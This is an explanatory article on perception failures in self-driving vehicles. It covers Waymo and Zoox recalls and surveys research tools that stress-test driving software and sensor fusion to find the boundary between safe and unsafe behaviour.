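Waymo rolled out the updated software to its whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. It states that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions but gives no rates. The last reported collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing does not specify which version that vehicle was running.

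### School buses and floodwater

In some cases, the vehicle detected the hazard and began to respond correctly, but the response ended too soon or was insufficient. These cases are relevant because a stack can fail even after it detects a hazard, when one rule weakens the effect of another.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or began to stop for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, attributes this to a design meant to keep robotaxis from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could treat a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it on to clear the path.

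That feature had not caused this problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the vehicle predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the vehicle as blocking a bus that had stopped to let children on or off. The failure depended on both the old feature and the new prediction method. Terrosi and colleagues found a comparable effect when they retrained a driving network but left its monitor unchanged.

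Waymo installed a correction in November 2025 and reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the correction, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The correction may have been incomplete, or the vehicles may have passed buses for other reasons as well.

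Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded roads covered 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) acknowledges that the vehicle detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The incident happened in San Antonio, according to TTNews (2026), and Waymo then temporarily suspended service there.

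The detection filter therefore worked, and the weakness was in the vehicle's response. Waymo says the problem occurs on higher-speed roads, where the vehicle "may slow but not stop". The company does not explain this behaviour, but the designers may have wanted stronger evidence before allowing a full stop on a fast road, to avoid needless braking for puddles. While it developed a permanent remedy, Waymo kept its vehicles away from places and weather in which they were likely to encounter a flooded fast road.

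### Driving between the cones

Waymo's freeway problems of 2026 are the largest group of incidents and the hardest to classify. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (Waymo, 2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives the company's account of the spring incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) give details of the autumn incidents from a later recall filing.

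| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, Waymo vehicles drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones on six occasions |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes |
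| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three vehicles enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from the state's freeways |

The April incidents look like simple recognition failures, since Waymo states that the vehicles "did not recognize" the closure signs. For the May incidents, Waymo says the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

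The filing is too brief to show which of three failures occurred. If the software did not recognise the zone, a perception filter missed it. If the software recognised the zone but ranked another hazard as more urgent, the planner ranked the hazards poorly despite having correct information. If the software recognised the zone so weakly that the other hazard outweighed it, the failure lay in a gap between perception and planning.

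Driving between cones suggests another gap. A vehicle that passes between two cones without hitting either may well have detected both, but it also needs to recognise that the row of cones closes the lane. A system could keep every cone as an obstacle to steer around and still miss the closure, because no single cone shows that the lane is closed. This is an inference from the vehicles' path, as Waymo has not published what the vehicles detected.

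The June remedy addressed both explanations. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made vehicles slow down when they detect that they may be in one. It also let remote staff help more. Waymo had already tried operational measures in April, before the May incidents. Vehicles still entered closed lanes in the autumn, but the public record does not establish whether the cause was the same.

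These incidents came in clusters. The 13 entries in April and May fell on only three dates, seven of them on one day. Vehicles with the same software apparently met the same closures and made the same mistake, as with the towed truck. The number of incidents therefore overstates the number of separate software weaknesses, but a single weakness can endanger many vehicles within hours.

### The November recalls and California's freeway ban

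California's Department of Motor Vehicles removed freeways from Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026. The agency cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

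The sources disagree about the date of one important incident. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three vehicles entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, whereas the recall documents list three entries on 9 November. If these are the same event, the date determines whether it happened before or after the software update of 6 November. The company's filing, as Wilkins quotes it, puts three entries after the update, so the update was not enough to keep at least those vehicles out of closures.

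The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in which a robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass highway police during a *traffic break*. In a traffic break, police cars zigzag slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The robotaxi probably detected the police cars, since it tried to drive around them, but apparently did not treat their movement as an instruction to stay behind.

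On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Reports differ on their size, but 4,488 vehicles each is the better supported figure. Rivers gives it for both recalls, based on the recall documents, and 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's published notice, gives it for the traffic-direction recall. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, cites an early report of 3,871 vehicles, which is the size of the June recall.

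Waymo had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem by the end of November and kept its vehicles off freeways. Wilkins quotes a description of the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Like the "and/or" wording in June, this description covers both recognition and response.

The traffic-direction recall looks more like a gap between filters. According to Claims Journal, a robotaxi followed an officer's directions, then was in a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to 界面, the defect is that a vehicle may not stay stopped after initially obeying an officer's signal. These accounts suggest that the software detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but did not keep following the instruction once the officer was out of view.

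If so, the failure resembles the lost track in the Cruise crash, because in both cases the vehicle had correct information about a person and then acted as if it no longer applied. But it is unclear from the public accounts whether the software lost the officer's track, let the instruction expire or followed some other cue, such as a green light. Waymo finished installing an update for this problem on 6 November.

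### Smoke

Zoox recalled all its robotaxis in July 2026, after one drove into heavy smoke on 20 June at a fire scene that had no cones around it. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with guidance from a Zoox employee. The safety recall report attributes the problem to software that "may fail to detect heavy smoke" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*).

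This looks like a recognition failure in one part of the system, but filters could have contributed. A filter that removes dust and spray from lidar data might also remove smoke, and with it the evidence of a fire. Another filter would then have to recognise that visibility ahead was poor. Zoox does not say in its description whether anything like this happened. The hard braking suggests that some part of the stack responded, but only once the vehicle was inside the scene.

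### The Santa Monica investigation

A crash still under investigation might provide better evidence. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi that had just dropped off a passenger by a school in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old pupil who was crossing mid-block in the school zone. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. To show whether filters contributed, investigators would need to establish when each sensor first detected the child, when the software confirmed a track and when it decided to brake. The NTSB published such a sequence for the Tempe crash, but none of Waymo's recall filings contains one.

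## How can tests search for the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour?

Crashes and recalls reveal a gap only after a vehicle has encountered it, but developers are supposed to look for gaps earlier. Under the 2019 version of ISO 21448, they should identify unsafe situations and show that these are sufficiently implausible, as Riccio and Tonella (2020) note in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. Testers can't find such situations by reading a neural network's code, so they have to search for them by running the network.

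Most search methods follow the same loop. A program generates a test scene, runs the driving software on it, usually in a simulator, and scores how close the result came to a failure. It then alters the most promising scenes and repeats.

### Why ordinary tests rarely reach a gap

Testing each filter alone cannot reveal a gap that depends on the previous filter's output, as with the two radar filters that Brühl and colleagues measured.

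Testing on randomly sampled ordinary scenes runs the whole stack, but rarely near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Suppose the stack loses an object only if the scene is among the hardest 5% for each of three filters. If those conditions are independent, one scene in 8,000 meets all three, and a test of 1,000 random scenes has an 88% chance of containing none. Shared weaknesses make such scenes more common in practice, but most recorded driving is still uneventful.

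### Boundary values and combinations

Software testers have two long-established techniques for reaching such cases. One, *boundary-value testing*, places inputs on and next to a threshold, where programmers often make mistakes. For a detector threshold of 0.35, a tester would try scores of 0.34, 0.35 and 0.36.

*Combinatorial testing* tries a chosen subset of the possible combinations of conditions. Three levels each of light, rain, distance and clothing make 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of levels from different conditions. Those nine tests can miss a gap that appears only when three conditions occur together, because they include only a third of the possible triples. Covering every triple takes 27 tests.

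The two techniques work well together on a published rule from the Intel Labs monitor. Two thresholds divide each of the monitor's three scores into three bands. The rule gives the same result throughout any combination of bands, so 27 tests, one per combination, map it completely. The rule keeps 15 combinations and discards 12. In nine of those 12, the height score is 0.5 or less. The other three make up the gap at height scores between 0.5 and 0.9.

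But these tests feed scores directly into the rule. On a road, a tester can choose a box's size, colour and position, but not its height score. The tester does not know in advance which box will score 0.89, and so has to search for the real objects that lie at the boundary.

### A small search by halving

Suppose a box lies on the road, and a tester can vary its height and its reflectivity, the share of laser light it returns. The vehicle can safely drive over anything lower than 15 cm. Two channels run in parallel. In this invented example, the detector's score is

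height in cm ÷ 100 + reflectivity in % ÷ 200

and the detector keeps the box if the score is at least 0.35. A safety monitor ignores reflectivity and keeps any box at least 20 cm high. The tester knows neither rule and sees only whether each channel keeps the box.

The search starts with two boxes that each reflect 10% of the light. The detector keeps one that is 50 cm high and discards one that is 18 cm high. The tester tries the height halfway between them, 34 cm. The detector keeps that box, so the boundary lies between 18 and 34 cm. The next halfway heights are 26 cm (discarded), 30 cm (kept), 28 cm (discarded) and 29 cm (discarded). After five halvings, the boundary lies between 29 and 30 cm. Five more would narrow the range to about 0.03 cm.

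The monitor keeps the 29 cm box, so the stack as a whole does not miss it. The tester then moves along the detector's boundary by raising the reflectivity in steps and repeating the halving at each step.

| Reflectivity | Tallest box the detector discards | Shortest box it keeps | Does the monitor keep the discarded box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 cm | 30 cm | Yes |
| 20% | 24 cm | 25 cm | Yes |
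| 30% | 19 cm | 20 cm | No |
| 40% | 14 cm | 15 cm | No, but the vehicle can drive over it |

At 30% reflectivity, both channels miss a box 19 cm high, and the vehicle would hit it. The tester can then hold the height at 19 cm and vary the reflectivity, which shows that both channels miss the box when its reflectivity is below 32%. The gap consists of fairly dark boxes between 15 and 20 cm high.

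Random testing would have found this gap too, since it contains about 2% of all boxes between 15 cm and 1 metre high. Halving saves more work when the gap is smaller, but it assumes there is only one boundary between the two starting boxes. If a network keeps boxes of 50 cm, discards those of 40 cm and keeps those of 30 cm, halving can miss the band around 40 cm. It also assumes the detector gives the same result each time, whereas a real one may keep a box in one scan and discard it in the next. And with dozens of variables instead of two, there are too many directions to search by hand.

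### Pairs of nearly identical scenes

Riccio and Tonella's tool, DeepJanus, automatically searches for pairs of similar inputs with opposite outcomes. They tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits and on a network that steers a car in the BeamNG driving simulator. For the car, each input is a road whose shape depends on control points, and the weather is always clear.

The search starts with 12 pairs of roads. Each pair consists of a road on which the car stays in its lane and a slightly altered copy of that road. In each generation, the tool moves a control point in one road of a pair, runs the simulator and calculates two scores.

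The first score uses a margin for each road, calculated as half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. The margin is negative if the car leaves the lane. The tool multiplies the two margins. If the product is positive, both roads have the same outcome, and the tool tries to shrink the product towards zero. If it is negative, the car passes on one road and fails on the other, so the pair straddles the boundary.

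The second score is higher when the two roads in a pair are similar to each other and the pair differs from those found so far. An archive stores the successful pairs. If a new pair is too similar to a stored one, the tool keeps only the pair whose two roads are more alike. The search stops after 100 generations.

Riccio and Tonella compared a well-trained steering network with a poorly trained one that had learned from a single type of road. They checked the roads on which each network failed against US guidelines for the tightest permitted curve. Of the 229 roads on which the poorly trained network failed, 56 met the guidelines. Only 1 of the well-trained network's 142 did, and the radius of that road's tightest curve was only 11 cm above the minimum. The well-trained network therefore failed almost only on roads that engineers would not build. But the test, run at 15 mph (24 km/h), varied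 only the road's shape, so the network might still fail on ordinary roads in fog.

A pair like this would show an engineer which small change, such as a slightly darker coat, makes a perception filter discard a pedestrian it would otherwise keep.

### Test inputs from learned models

DeepJanus needs a hand-made description of its inputs, such as a road's control points. Some newer tools instead use a learned generative model, which turns a list of numbers (a point in its *latent space*) into a realistic image. Small changes to the numbers usually change the image gradually.

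*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) presents ARGUS, a method that mixes a small part of one class of image into another in latent space, which makes a classifier more likely to err. The paper tests ARGUS on three image collections and six networks, and reports that retraining on the generated images can improve accuracy. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies searches for images on which a classifier's confidence is balanced between classes. It reports that restricting the generator to more typical images makes them more realistic but less varied.

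This work tests single networks that process images. To test a whole stack in the same way, a generator would have to produce camera, lidar and radar data that match each other and stay consistent over time. Otherwise, filters could give conflicting results about an object only because the generated data are inconsistent.

### Harmful interactions between driving functions

Some failures appear only when several parts of a system run together. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for such failures in two versions of SafeDrive, a partial self-driving system from the company IEE. SafeDrive has four functions: keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, obeying traffic signs, braking for pedestrians and braking for other obstacles. Their commands can conflict, for example if one accelerates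 to follow the car ahead while another brakes for a pedestrian. An *integration component* decides which command reaches the brakes.

The search tool, FITEST, varies nine values, including the speeds of the cars, the pedestrian's starting position and the density of fog. It has a separate goal for each combination of a branch in the integration component's decision logic and a safety requirement, such as not hitting a pedestrian. The score for a goal falls from 3 to 0 in stages:

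- Above 2, the test has not yet reached the branch.
- Between 1 and 2, it has reached the branch, but the component has not replaced the responsible function's command with a less safe one.
- Between 0 and 1, the component has made such a replacement, but the car has not broken the requirement.
- At 0, the car has broken it.

When a test reaches 0, the tool stores it and drops that goal. The search stops once no goals remain or after 12 hours.

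The researchers counted a failure only if the car broke a requirement with all four functions running but met it when the responsible function ran alone. Testing that function alone could not have revealed the failure. They compared the full score with two simpler ones and ran each search 20 times.

| Score that guides the search | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
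|---|---|---|
| Reaching branches | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Reaching branches and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Full score, including unsafe replacements | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches ran every branch of the integration component, so a test suite can cover every decision in the code and still miss most of these failures. IEE's engineers had designed both versions to resolve the conflicts they knew about. When the researchers showed them four randomly chosen failures, the engineers confirmed that all four were new and identified ways to prevent them. In *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*, Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) went on to study how software could repair such failures.

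SafeDrive's integration component discards commands, not detections, so this evidence applies to perception filters only by analogy, though a fairly close one. In both cases, one part responds correctly to a hazard and another cancels the response. In Waymo's school-bus recall, a rule for clearing the bus's path likewise cancelled a correct stop.

Interactions can also arise between vehicles. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) propose searching for varied interactions among several self-driving vehicles, in scenes as simple as possible.

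### Searching over scenes and detector errors together

A detector's mistake may be harmless in one scene and fatal in another, so Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) vary the mistake and the scene together in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*. Their tool, MLCSHE, generates the detector's output itself and passes it to the rest of the driving software, so it can explore mistakes that any present or future detector might make.

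MLCSHE evolves scenes and detector outputs as two separate populations. It combines members of each into complete tests and rates each member by the best test it takes part in. The experiments used Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Seven values describe the scene, such as the weather and pedestrian density, and 11 more describe each of up to two reported objects, for a total of 29. A test is unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

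CARLA moves pedestrians at random, so a single result can be due to chance. MLCSHE estimates what share of similar tests are unsafe and places the boundary where that share is 10%. Each test's score is the largest plausible difference between the true share and 10%, divided by 0.9 to keep it between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. If the estimate is 10%, give or take 5 percentage points, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.056. A test scores worse when few similar tests have been simulated, because the margin of error is wide.

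Each search ran about 1,300 simulations of around five minutes each. The table gives the average number of distinct boundary tests over ten runs. The ordinary evolutionary search used the same score but evolved all 29 values as one unit.

| Highest score that counts as near the boundary | Random search | Ordinary evolutionary search | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
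| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

MLCSHE found the most tests except at the strictest limit in the table. At a limit of 0.01, none of the methods found any, because such a small margin of error would take roughly 4,000 simulations around a single test. Random search is probably better than these figures suggest. Its tests lie far apart, so each has few neighbours and therefore scores poorly even if it is on the boundary.

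The invented detector outputs are also simple, with each reported object moving in a straight line across the image from a start position to an end position. The search can therefore produce a late detection or a phantom car, but it can hardly produce the intermittent detections of a pedestrian that delay a track.

Some of the outputs may be ones no real detector would produce. Sharifi and colleagues argue that these are harmless because a vehicle will never encounter them. That is true for a monitor built from the results, but the search still uses part of its limited budget on them.

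### The likeliest path to a failure

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The search does not require knowing how the system works internally. It controls the system's surroundings at each time step and records what happens.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). At each step, the search chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how much noise enters the car's measurements of them. It receives a small penalty for each unlikely choice and a very large one if the run ends without a collision. The highest-scoring run is therefore the collision that requires the least unusual behaviour.

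In one of the three scenarios, a collision required almost nothing unusual. The pedestrian kept walking, and the car hit them because its software filtered out anyone who was not yet on the road. The search exposed this flaw even though it was given no information about the filter.

The amount of simulation required depends heavily on how the search chooses its next step. In the first scenario, a neural network that learned by trial and error needed about 800,000 simulator steps. A tree search, which branches out from promising sequences, needed 491 million, including the 100 repeated runs the researchers considered necessary for a reliable result.

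### Stress-testing a chain of perception filters

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to perception. It tested three components in series: the lidar detector PointPillars, a tracker, and a network that predicts where each vehicle will go. The researchers added simulated rain to lidar recordings of 123 real scenes from the nuScenes dataset and searched for the most likely pattern of disturbances that caused a failure. They defined a failure as a lost track, a position error above 2 metres or a prediction error above 15 metres. The search ran for at most 2,000 iterations per scene.

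As baselines, the researchers used random rain patterns and an attack that deletes the laser points on which the detector relies most.

| Method | Scenes with a failure | Average share of points removed from the affected vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.03% |
| Guided search, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.03% |
| Random, heavier rain | 25.1% | 0.05% |
| Guided search, heavier rain | 51.2% | 0.04% |
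| Attack on the detector | 69.1% | 8.1% |

In heavier rain, guidance doubled the number of scenes where the search found a failure. The attack succeeded in more scenes, but only by deleting far more of the vehicle than the rain did.

Another example shows how a small error can grow along the chain. The search deleted 15 points from a turning car at a single moment. The detector still found the car but reported it facing almost the opposite way, and the predicted path then went in the wrong direction. A test that checked only whether the detector had found the car would have counted this as a success.

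In the rain tests, every failure in the table occurred in the tracker. The rain degraded the detections, and tracking failed before prediction could. When the researchers repeated the lighter-rain test and ignored tracking failures, the guided search found prediction failures in 29.3% of scenes. A search that stops at the first failure in a chain can therefore leave weaknesses in later filters untested.

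Some of these failures are false alarms. In one scene, rain made a car that was driving straight appear to turn into the test vehicle's lane, which could cause needless braking.

### Unrealistic scenes

A test program that is rewarded for causing any failure will produce some strange ones. In two of the three scenarios that Koren and colleagues tested, the pedestrian was at fault for the collision, and engineers had no reason to change the car. The researchers propose counting only collisions that are the vehicle's fault, which requires a formal definition of blame.

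Adaptive stress testing already favours likely events, but it calculates likelihood from an assumed model. In the crosswalk study, the average pedestrian holds a steady course, though the researchers acknowledge that real behaviour depends on more than that. A model based on people at crosswalks would have given the Tempe pedestrian's path a very low probability, so the search might have missed it. Discarding unlikely scenes can therefore repeat the mistake the test is supposed to find.

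Checking realism after the search is safer, as Riccio and Tonella did using road-building guidelines. No such guidelines exist for most things that can lie, fall or walk on a road, so an engineer has to judge scenes containing them one at a time.

### Many copies of one failure

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to rediscover the same types of failure, often ones the vehicle could not have avoided. They added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a wider range of failures. Other methods also address the repetition: DeepJanus uses an archive, and FITEST drops each goal once a test has reached it.

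The number of different failures a search finds depends on how much two tests must differ to count as distinct. In the MLCSHE experiment, with the most generous limit for closeness to the boundary, the tool found an average of 315 distinct tests when they had to differ by 10% of the greatest possible difference, and 26 when they had to differ by 30%. Many different scenes can trigger the same weakness in the software, so neither figure is a count of separate weaknesses.

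### Faults of the simulator

A search finds errors in the simulator as readily as errors in the driving software, since both improve its score. If simulated fog blocks too much light, the search will report misses that would not happen on a road. Engineers can catch these false reports by restaging the scene on a test track. Hazards missing from the simulator are harder to notice. If it leaves out reflections from wet asphalt, no search in it will find the misses they cause.

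Sharifi and colleagues argue that the violations they found are real because the complete system ran in its simulated environment. The violations are real failures of Pylot in CARLA, but they might not occur on a street. The method writes the detector's output directly, so it depends less on whether simulated obstacles look realistic to the detector, a common weakness of simulated tests.

Delecki and colleagues avoided much of the problem by adding artificial rain to real recordings. But a recorded scene continues unchanged even if the software brakes late, so the test can show that the software lost track of an object but not whether this would have led to a crash.

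### The joint boundary of several filters

None of these searches directly targets the joint boundary of several perception filters. DeepJanus tests one network, MLCSHE varies the output of one detector, and FITEST searches for conflicts between commands. Delecki and colleagues come closest, because they test a detector, tracker and predictor that run as a chain. But their score covers only whether the chain failed and how likely the disturbance was, not how close each filter was to its threshold. The chain also has no safety monitor running alongside it.

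FITEST's staged score suggests how a more direct search could work. For the box on the road, the program would record how far the detector's score exceeds 0.35 and how far the height exceeds the monitor's 20 cm threshold, counting each margin as zero once that channel discards the box. It would then put the margins on a common scale, add them and search for real hazards with a total of zero, which both channels miss. Testers would need every filter's internal scores, which the developer has but an outside tester usually does not.

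Lee's *differential* version of adaptive stress testing needs less access. It looks for failures that occur in one system but not another. A tester could use it to compare a stack with and without one filter, or before and after retraining, and find hazards that the vehicle misses only because of the change.

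## What have tests of combined camera, radar and lidar systems found?

Combining sensors should remove many misses, because the lidar detector may still find a pedestrian that the camera detector overlooks. It helped on ordinary recordings from nuScenes, where Cao and colleagues report an average precision of 55.0% for their camera detector and 65.5% for their lidar detector, with 100% being perfect. Four detectors that use both sensors reached 67.3% to 72.1%. But combining sensors also adds a filter, because when they disagree, the software must decide which evidence to use and may discard the correct detection.

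### Where fusion discards evidence

Fusion designs differ mainly in when they combine the data, and this determines what they can lose.

*Early fusion* combines raw or lightly processed data. One method, PointPainting, labels each lidar point with what the camera image shows at that spot. If an object returns no lidar points, there is nothing to label, so the method misses the object even if the camera captured it clearly.

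*Mid-level fusion*, also called deep fusion, combines features, the intermediate patterns that neural networks extract from each sensor's data. With this method, the losses depend on the network's design. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a detector called TransFusion chooses its candidate objects from lidar data alone and uses camera data afterwards. If the lidar data yields no candidate for a pedestrian, the camera data cannot add one.

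*Late fusion* runs a complete detector for each sensor and combines the resulting lists of objects. Each detector normally applies its own confidence threshold first, so the detectors can discard two weak detections of the same person before the software combines them.

In a fourth design, *weak fusion*, data from one sensor determines which parts of the other's data the software examines. For example, the software may draw boxes around objects in the camera image and process only the lidar points inside those boxes. This puts the sensors in series, because the lidar detector never receives the points from an object the camera misses.

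Late fusion also needs *gating*, the step that determines whether two detections belong to the same object. The gate is the largest difference in position or speed that the software accepts as a match. Suppose the camera places a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and the radar places them at 54 metres. With a gate of 4 metres, the software treats the detections as two unconfirmed objects, and a rule that requires a match between both sensors would discard both. A gate of 8 metres would match them, but it could also match the camera's detection of the pedestrian to the radar return from a parked car at 67 metres.

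### Crashes caused by a fusion rule

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, tested whether such choices can cause crashes. They studied Openpilot, driver-assistance software that steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises. It uses late fusion to combine camera and radar estimates of the vehicle ahead. The default rule works as follows:

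1. If the car is moving slowly and radar reports a vehicle close ahead, use the closest radar detection.
2. Otherwise, if the camera detector is not more than 50% confident of any vehicle, report that there is none.
3. Otherwise, use the radar detection that best matches the camera's. If none matches, use the camera's estimate.

Except at low speed, radar therefore cannot make the car react to a vehicle that the camera detector identifies with low confidence. In the Williston crash, too, the camera's failure to detect a vehicle was enough to prevent braking.

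The researchers' tool, FusED, uses an evolutionary search like those in DeepJanus and FITEST. It runs Openpilot in the CARLA simulator on a straight local road and a curved highway, each with six other vehicles. The search varies the weather, the light, and the vehicles' types, speeds and lane changes. It favours scenarios in which the car crashes or nearly crashes, and those in which the fused estimate is wrong while at least one sensor's is right during the last 2.5 seconds before a crash. An estimate counts as wrong if it is off by more than 4 metres in distance ahead, 1 metre sideways or 2.5 m/s in relative speed. Each search ran ten generations of 50 simulations.

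Even when the fused estimate is wrong, a crash might have happened anyway, for instance because the car had no room to stop. FusED therefore replays each crash with a different fusion step, which always selects the sensor estimate closest to the truth. If the car no longer crashes, the researchers attribute the crash to fusion. The comparison works only if nothing else changes, so they removed the random communication delays between Openpilot and the simulator. They then reran 100 crashes and 100 safe drives without changing the fusion step, and every outcome stayed the same.

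The replacement step uses true positions from the simulator, which no real vehicle has. The replay therefore shows that a sensor had the information needed to avoid the crash, but not that a practical rule would have chosen that sensor. The replay can also overlook crashes that fusion caused, if always choosing the best single sensor would not prevent them.

Tests of Openpilot's default fusion rule and a method from MathWorks found more than 150 crashes caused by fusion. The MathWorks method tracks camera and radar detections together and reports the closest vehicles in the car's lane. The last column gives the number of crashes avoided with a revised version of this method.

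| Road | Fusion method | Distinct crashes caused by fusion | Avoided after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local road | Openpilot default | 52 | 43 |
| Local road | MathWorks | 26 | 14 |
| Highway | Openpilot default | 78 | 67 |
| Highway | MathWorks | 26 | 13 |

FusED found 25% to 58% more distinct crashes than the better of two simpler searches. Two crashes counted as distinct if the car's speed differed noticeably at some point along the road. The counts do not measure how often fusion causes crashes in ordinary driving, because the search was designed to find such crashes.

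In one case, a car ahead collided with another while changing lanes and blocked the road. Radar located the car accurately. The camera detector also found it, but with 49.9% confidence, so Openpilot reported no vehicle and hit the car.

Another crash came from the matching step. The camera detector overestimated the distance to the car ahead, so Openpilot matched that estimate to the radar return from a truck in the next lane. It then used the truck's data and braked too late. In a crash with the MathWorks method, the software ignored an accurate radar detection of a police car that was cutting in, because the car was not yet in the same lane.

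Giving radar priority over the camera might stop the car from passing slower vehicles in neighbouring lanes. The revised method instead also checks for vehicles moving sideways towards the car's lane. It prevented 137 of the 182 crashes in the table, but Zhong and colleagues tested it only on crashes they had already found, so it could still cause new crashes or needless braking in other situations.

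### Adding a car to a recording

A simulator contains the true position of every object, but people usually have to label the objects in real recordings by hand. *Metamorphic testing* avoids much of this work. The tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the software's output, or should affect it only in a known way. For example, if the software detects a cyclist on the right, it should still detect the cyclist after the tester adds a parked car on the left.

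Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used this method in *MultiTest* on camera and lidar data from KITTI, a public driving dataset. Their tool inserts a 3D model of a car into a recorded scene. The software under test should then detect the new car and everything it detected before.

The inserted car must look realistic in both the camera image and the lidar data. MultiTest first identifies the road surface in the lidar data and picks a position and heading where the car would not overlap anything. It then simulates the laser pulses that would hit the car, adds measurement noise and removes the points that the car would hide. Finally, it renders the same car in the camera image and adjusts the colours. The inserted car's outlines in the two sensors' data overlapped by an average of 82% with MultiTest, but only 1% when the researchers combined two older tools that each handle one sensor.

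They inserted cars into 200 recorded scenes and counted errors in three-dimensional detection. These are the results for cars placed at random valid positions:

| System | Design | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Lidar only | 34 | 67 |
| CLOCs | Late fusion | 90 | 38 |
| FConv | Weak fusion | 135 | 65 |
| EPNet | Deep fusion | 31 | 10 |

The same group's earlier benchmark used Second as the lidar detector inside CLOCs. If this test did too, adding a camera to Second reduced false detections from 67 to 38 but raised misses from 34 to 90. Part of the increase in misses may come from the test's confidence threshold of 0.5, because fusion changes the confidence scores. The systems also did not all face identical insertions. EPNet, another fusion system, had the fewest errors of both kinds, so when fusion reduces false detections, it does not always increase misses.

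MultiTest can also search for difficult positions, giving most weight to misses close to the vehicle. This raised the number of missed objects to 51 for Second, 153 for CLOCs, 178 for FConv and 49 for EPNet. Retraining on some of the altered scenes raised average precision on the remaining scenes from 69% to 86% across all the systems tested, including a camera-only one. But the remaining scenes contained the same kind of artificial cars, so the gain on real roads may be smaller. MultiTest tests single moments rather than sequences, so it cannot show whether a tracker would have recovered a missed object.

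### Comparing two systems

*Differential testing* gives the same input to two systems that should agree, and treats a difference in their outputs as a possible error. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran Baidu's Apollo driving software through 100 simulated scenarios for each type of sensor fault, with and without the fault. They attributed unsafe driving to the fault only if Apollo drove safely without it. They used a search algorithm to adjust each fault to be as harmful as possible.

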